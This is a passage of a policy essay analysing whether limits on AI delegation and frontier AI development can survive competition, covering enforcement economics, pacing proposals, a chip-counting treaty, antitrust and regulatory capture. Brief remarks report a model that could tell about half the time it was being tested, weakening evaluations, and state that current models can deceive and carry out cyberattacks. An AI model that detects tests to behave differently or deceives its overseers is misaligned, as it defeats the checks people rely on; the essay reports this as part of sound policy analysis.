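Kulveit and colleagues summarise two earlier works that apply a similar argument to states. Dafoe (2015) argues that economic and military competition constrains large-scale outcomes, even if everyone can make less competitive choices for a time. A state might keep human officers in charge of its air defences for years, but if automated defences win wars, most of the states that last will have them. MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that a technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off by making unequal kinds of state more competitive. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

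Critch and Russell (2023) describe companies that automate to work faster and then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies. A firm that kept human approvals would be slower and would also lose trading partners.

The argument is strongest where delegation decides who survives, as it might in a war or in high-speed trading. It is much weaker for the benefits agency, because the agency has no rival. Its original 400 caseworkers cost €20 million a year, and continuing to pay them would not make a country lose a war. The pressure on such an agency comes mainly from its budget, and a legislature can choose to keep paying them.

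Competitors can also change the rules under which they compete. In early nineteenth-century Britain, a mill owner who stopped employing small children had higher costs than competitors who still employed them. The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and created paid inspectors to enforce the ban. Rival mills also had to comply, so an owner could obey the law without losing business to another British mill, though he might still lose business to a foreign one.

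### What a firm gains by skipping a wait

Whether a firm obeys a rule depends partly on what it would gain by breaking it. Suppose a firm has yearly revenue of $10 billion, and letting an AI system set its prices would raise this by 4%, or $400 million a year. The law requires a three-month wait before the system may start. Ignoring costs, the firm would gain $100 million by skipping the wait.

If G is the gain, F the fine and p the probability that the authorities catch the firm, then a firm that cares only about money will obey when

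p · F > G

A $500 million fine deters a violation worth $100 million only if the authorities catch more than one violator in five.

Now suppose that starting three months early also wins the firm a market worth $5 billion. The firm would skip the wait even if it were certain to pay the fine. If the authorities catch one violator in five, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion to deter the firm. That is two and a half years' revenue, which the firm probably couldn't pay. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* considers this limit unjustified when the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate.

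The authorities could also take away the gain, for instance by voiding every contract that the firm won with the system. A firm that they catch then keeps nothing and still pays the fine, so the condition becomes

p > G / (G + F)

The authorities now need to catch about 17% of violators for the $100 million gain, but they would still need to catch 91% for the $5 billion market.

Real companies also care about their reputation, and their executives fear prison, a penalty they can't pass on to shareholders, so the calculation overstates how often firms would cheat. It still shows that a penalty large enough to deter cheating on an ordinary delegation can be far too small when the delegation decides who wins a race.

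### When every rival has to wait

The firm's choice also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose it has one rival of the same size, and whichever firm starts three months earlier takes $5 billion of business from the other. The following are the firm's results without any penalty, in millions of dollars, compared with both firms waiting.

| | The rival waits | The rival skips the wait |
|---|---|---|
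| The firm waits | 0 | −5,000 |
| The firm skips the wait | +5,100 | +100 |

Skipping is better by $5.1 billion whatever the rival does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes the same problem among AI companies. Every week that one holds back, the others can win its customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first, even if all think a slowdown would make AI safer.

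If both firms obey a law that makes them wait, neither has to fear losing $5 billion, and each gives up only $100 million, or 1% of its yearly revenue. But each is still tempted to skip the wait secretly, because it would take the market if its rival obeyed.

Checking reduces the temptation to cheat. Suppose each firm can see what the other is doing and may start as soon as it discovers a breach. A firm that cheats then gets only the lead it builds before the discovery. If a 91-day lead is worth $5 billion and a shorter one proportionally less, each day is worth about $55 million. A firm caught after a week gains about $385 million from its lead and up to $100 million from its own early start, or about $485 million at most. The $500 million fine, which was ten times too small without checking, is then just large enough, provided that discovery within a week is certain.

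Automated research makes this harder, because the value of a lead may grow faster than its length. 80,000 Hours notes that a company whose AI did all its research could do several months' work while a rival paused for one month. If each day of lead were worth three times as much, the rival would have to discover the breach within about two days.

### Five conditions and a ranking

The first condition is that complying costs companies little, because the more they gain by cheating, the more enforcement a rule needs. A rule costs them less if it restricts only the risky activity. According to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part is about $41 billion a year, so a company with such commitments would pay roughly $10 billion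 for idle computers if it stopped everything for 90 days. If the wait applied only to research with the newest model, the company could still use its computers to serve customers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenues to subsidise human participation in key sectors, which would reduce what firms gain by replacing people.

An equal burden requires competing firms to face the same rule at the same time. Identical wording is not always enough, since a $50 million audit costs a firm with $10 billion in revenue 0.5% of that revenue, but costs a start-up with $100 million in revenue half of it.

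The example of the two firms shows why others must be able to see a breach quickly. This is easier with a fixed waiting period than with a safety checkpoint, which stops a company until it has shown that its model is safe. Anyone with access to the company's records can check whether it waited 90 days. A checkpoint lasts exactly as long as necessary, but someone must judge the evidence. 80,000 Hours notes that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so passing the test proved less than it seemed to.

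Someone outside the competition then has to penalize companies that skip these mechanisms. Courts can refuse to enforce an unapproved decision, insurers can decline to cover it, and governments can buy only from companies that comply. Insurance works for ordinary harm, such as wrongly refused claims, because the insurer can estimate the cost and pay it, but it works badly for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too. Governments can also use their purchasing to discourage limits, as the Pentagon did when it replaced a supplier that would not drop its limits.

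Finally, the rule has to specify what happens when a rival defects. OpenAI's safety policy has such a clause, but it lets the company decide when to relax its requirements. If every firm may do that, a rumour of defection could end the arrangement. A safer version would have an outside body confirm the breach and decide within, say, 14 days whether the others may proceed, with the limit in force until then. That delay would be too long for the two firms above, so the accused firm would also have to stop in the meantime.

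The five families of mechanism meet these conditions to different degrees. The table ranks them from most to least likely to survive competition. The order is a judgement, and the details of a particular law could change it.

| Mechanism | Cost of obeying | Burden on rivals | Visible breach | Outside enforcement | If a rival defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | None until it expires | Equal with one date for all | Yes, the date is public | Courts | The renewal vote allows a response |
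| Ratification requirement | A delay at each new step | Equal if the law covers all | In public products, less so inside a firm | Courts and public buyers | The body can approve faster |
| Fallback capacity | A steady yearly cost | Heavier for firms that never had the staff | Through drills | Regulators and insurers | Little changes, if the reserve is small |
| Delegation cap | Grows as AI improves | Heaviest for the most automated | Only if everyone counts alike | Regulators | The body has to raise it |
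| Tripwire | None, then very high | Falls on the leader first | Only with access to internal data | Weak without outside evaluators | The leader has a strong case for ignoring it |

Tripwires are the least likely to survive competition because they require the most of a company when its lead is most valuable. The AI companies revised several promises as their models approached the thresholds, which is consistent with this. A cap also becomes harder to keep, but more gradually. The benefits agency gives up little by keeping 4,000 claims a day with caseworkers while the AI system makes many mistakes, but it gives up more each year as the system improves.

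A rule can also survive competition because it has no practical effect. Firms will tolerate a sunset clause if they expect the legislature to renew their authority automatically, as it must when nobody else can do the work. The clause therefore needs fallback capacity so that others can take over, but this costs more than the clause alone and is harder to maintain under competition. In general, the features that make a mechanism effective also increase the incentive to evade it.

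The mechanisms would rank differently between states, which have no common court. A cap could rank higher if it limited something physical that inspectors can count, such as computer chips.

### From coordinated pausing to a legal speed limit

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, is one of the earlier proposals for joint restraint. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate precautions were in place. The scheme could be voluntary, rest on an agreement or a shared auditor, or be required by law. A company that found a danger would not have to stop alone. But unless the law required testing, a company could avoid triggering a pause by testing less thoroughly.

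thezvi points out that the July 2026 letter from employees of AI companies called for preparing tools to slow development later, without asking anyone to slow down now, so people could sign it while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is and when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, and more than 1,300 employees had signed by the time Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress discussed it in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They think the government should take steps now that it would have little reason to regret if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. The letter's wide support shows that many employees want the option to slow down. It is weak evidence that the companies would use that option, since endorsing the letter did not put them at a competitive disadvantage.

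Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* explains why the company does not stop on its own. A pause by one company could begin at once, but it would mainly change which company leads. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if the others verifiably did so. Every leading company could say the same and keep racing, so someone first has to build a way to verify a pause.

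*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) suggests starting with embedded evaluators, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators come first because they make it possible to check the other promises, but they also have to be independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that could lose that much money has a reason to be lenient, so a public levy on the whole industry would be a better way to fund the work.

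The legislative proposals Amodei published in November are more specific. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists risk assessments before companies train or internally use advanced models, independent tests with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In passages that thezvi quotes, Amodei adds that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes.

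This plan meets more of the five conditions than a voluntary pause does. The wait would be a fairly small burden, it would apply to every American company at the frontier, evaluators could check it, and a government would enforce it. The plan also relies on slowing rivals abroad by restricting their access to advanced chips. Its weakest part is judging whether a model is safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, whom Common Dreams cites, argue that regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so their approval could make risky work look safe. thezvi similarly doubts that risk reports would be hard for a company to game if it wanted to.

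Critics also question whether Anthropic will lobby for such a law. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote that the company had so far supported only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggested writing the strong bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

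### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed design for verification between states is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to halt dangerous advances in AI, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since many 2025 models already exceeded the upper one.

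The design relies on chips because frontier AI needs thousands of them, they are expensive, and very few companies make them. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, would have to move to a monitored facility, as MIRI's *Summary* explains. A rough calculation shows what that threshold achieves. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them perform 8 × 10¹⁵. To reach the banned level they would need

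10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. They could reach the lower level in about two weeks. A cheat could also link many small clusters together, which is why the treaty restricts research into training across scattered sites. It restricts research into more efficient training methods too, because those would let a small cluster do more. Ideas are much harder to inspect than chips, and this part depends on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

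The treaty would have fairly complete rules for dealing with defection. Members could demand inspections at short notice, and a state would have five days to answer an accusation. Penalties would range from extra monitoring to sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on a facility that was developing superintelligence. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A conference would review the treaty every three years.

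Enforcement is weakest against the two most powerful members, the United States and China. They would run the treaty through a council that acts by consensus, and if one of them cheated, the council could not find against it without its agreement. The other could still act on its own evidence, so the treaty would ultimately depend on each side's fear of the other's response, as nuclear arms control does.

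The treaty would also require far greater sacrifices than a 90-day wait. Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking the exposure of secrets during inspections. They concede that the political will for it does not exist. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before another developer reached the frontier. MIRI therefore proposes starting with smaller steps, such as having countries track their domestic chips and notify each other of major training runs.

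*AI 2040: Plan A*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter halt, in which the United States and China would pause frontier research for a couple of years, with elaborate checks against cheating. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed, but adds that today's AI could support years of economic growth even if frontier development stopped. If so, a pause would do less economic harm than its opponents fear, which would make it easier to enforce.

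### Antitrust law

American competition law discourages companies from slowing down together. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says a pact to slow AI could be treated as strictly as price fixing because competitors would be agreeing to restrict output. A good motive may not help, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

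The wording of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow development with a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Courts would view the joint research more favorably, but it would not remove the companies' incentive to race.

Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever the courts decide, such a suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against talks. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks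 can take place without one.

A statute would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with each other, and American law generally protects companies that lobby for legislation together. A statute would also provide the equal burden and outside enforcement that a private pact lacks.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has been reluctant to pass such a law. Two days after Amodei's September essay, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a hoax, and asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports both reactions and describes the bills before Congress. One of them, the bipartisan Frontier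 Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk" and would impose civil or criminal penalties on companies that did not comply.

The White House instead produced a voluntary accord. Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 29 September, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. Its terms include internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord treats the signatories alike and may make some breaches more visible, but it sets no penalty and never requires anyone to decide whether development should continue.

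Rivalry with China gives the government its main reason for refusing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was also hostile, with the state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The plan makes this reading easy because it asks for cooperation while also calling for tighter limits on the chips China can buy. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists those limits among Amodei's conditions. They protect the American lead while American companies wait, but they also give China less reason to join.

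Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, a figure that Freedom Bunker repeats. This suggests how long a policy of waiting could last if only American companies followed it. If each new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait sets a company back 45 days, so four waits would use up a six-month lead and about eight would use up a 12-month lead. If each model speeds research by only 10%, each wait sets the company back about eight days and the lead lasts much longer. The United States could therefore begin alone at little risk, but it would need China's cooperation by the time AI greatly accelerates research.

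The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that an agreement among democracies is not enough, and that verification has to work between rivals who barely trust each other. The United States and China have made a small start. A White House document that Amodei refers to describes a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents.

### The charge of regulatory capture

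Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition, a problem known as regulatory capture. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that a constraint a company accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on rivals who did not choose it. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral campaigners and people who profit from the same rules "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal alcohol sellers and preachers who both supported bans on legal sales. Il Foglio thinks that Amodei plays both parts. The American Conservative expects the rules to crush new companies, which can't afford the same compliance staff. In a post reproduced by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, whose start-up makes AI videos, wrote that Amodei had given no thought to controlling the officials who would hold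 the off switch.

The charge is strongest against fixed costs such as audits, which burden small firms most. The Frontier Act would reduce that problem by basing its requirements on a company's revenue and resources. The charge is weaker against the waiting period, because a wait that applies only to frontier models holds back the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. A company that wanted to keep its lead would have no reason to ask for one, unless it expected the wait to replace something stricter, such as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose.

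Le Pogam's point about officials applies to every mechanism that relies on outside enforcement. An agency that can extend a wait indefinitely could favour one company, or let all of them through. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, allowing appeals to a court and putting a sunset clause on the agency's own powers would limit that risk.

### Whether a short delay is worth having

Even if competition eventually wears down every limit, a limit might still be useful while it lasts. Amodei argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, provided that researchers use the time to study how to make models safe. On this view, calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous models from the weak ones available then. Researchers can learn far more from today's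 models because these can deceive and carry out cyberattacks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, replies that the proposed delays are much too short. Häggström compares the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In this comparison, the September essay seemed to suggest slowing to 50, and Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the car only to 85, but the driver ought to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a decisive level of capability. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six 90-day waits would total 540. But if each model doubled the speed of research, even the longest wait in Amodei's plan would gain only about nine months, less than the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference.

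Häggström's comparison assumes that driving more slowly doesn't help the driver see. Even a short wait can lead to a longer stop if researchers learn something during it, or if an agency may extend it when they find a problem. But if nobody has to decide anything before the wait ends, it only postpones the danger.

Outside the AI companies, temporary limits can still help after they are repealed. Suppose a legislature makes the benefits agency keep a reserve of trained caseworkers, then repeals the rule after five years because neighbouring countries have automated further. The agency would still have practised caseworkers and readable files, and would lose them gradually, so for some years a new legislature could decide to return the work to people. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that stopgaps may be important steps towards more robust solutions, but that nobody yet has a concrete,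 plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.
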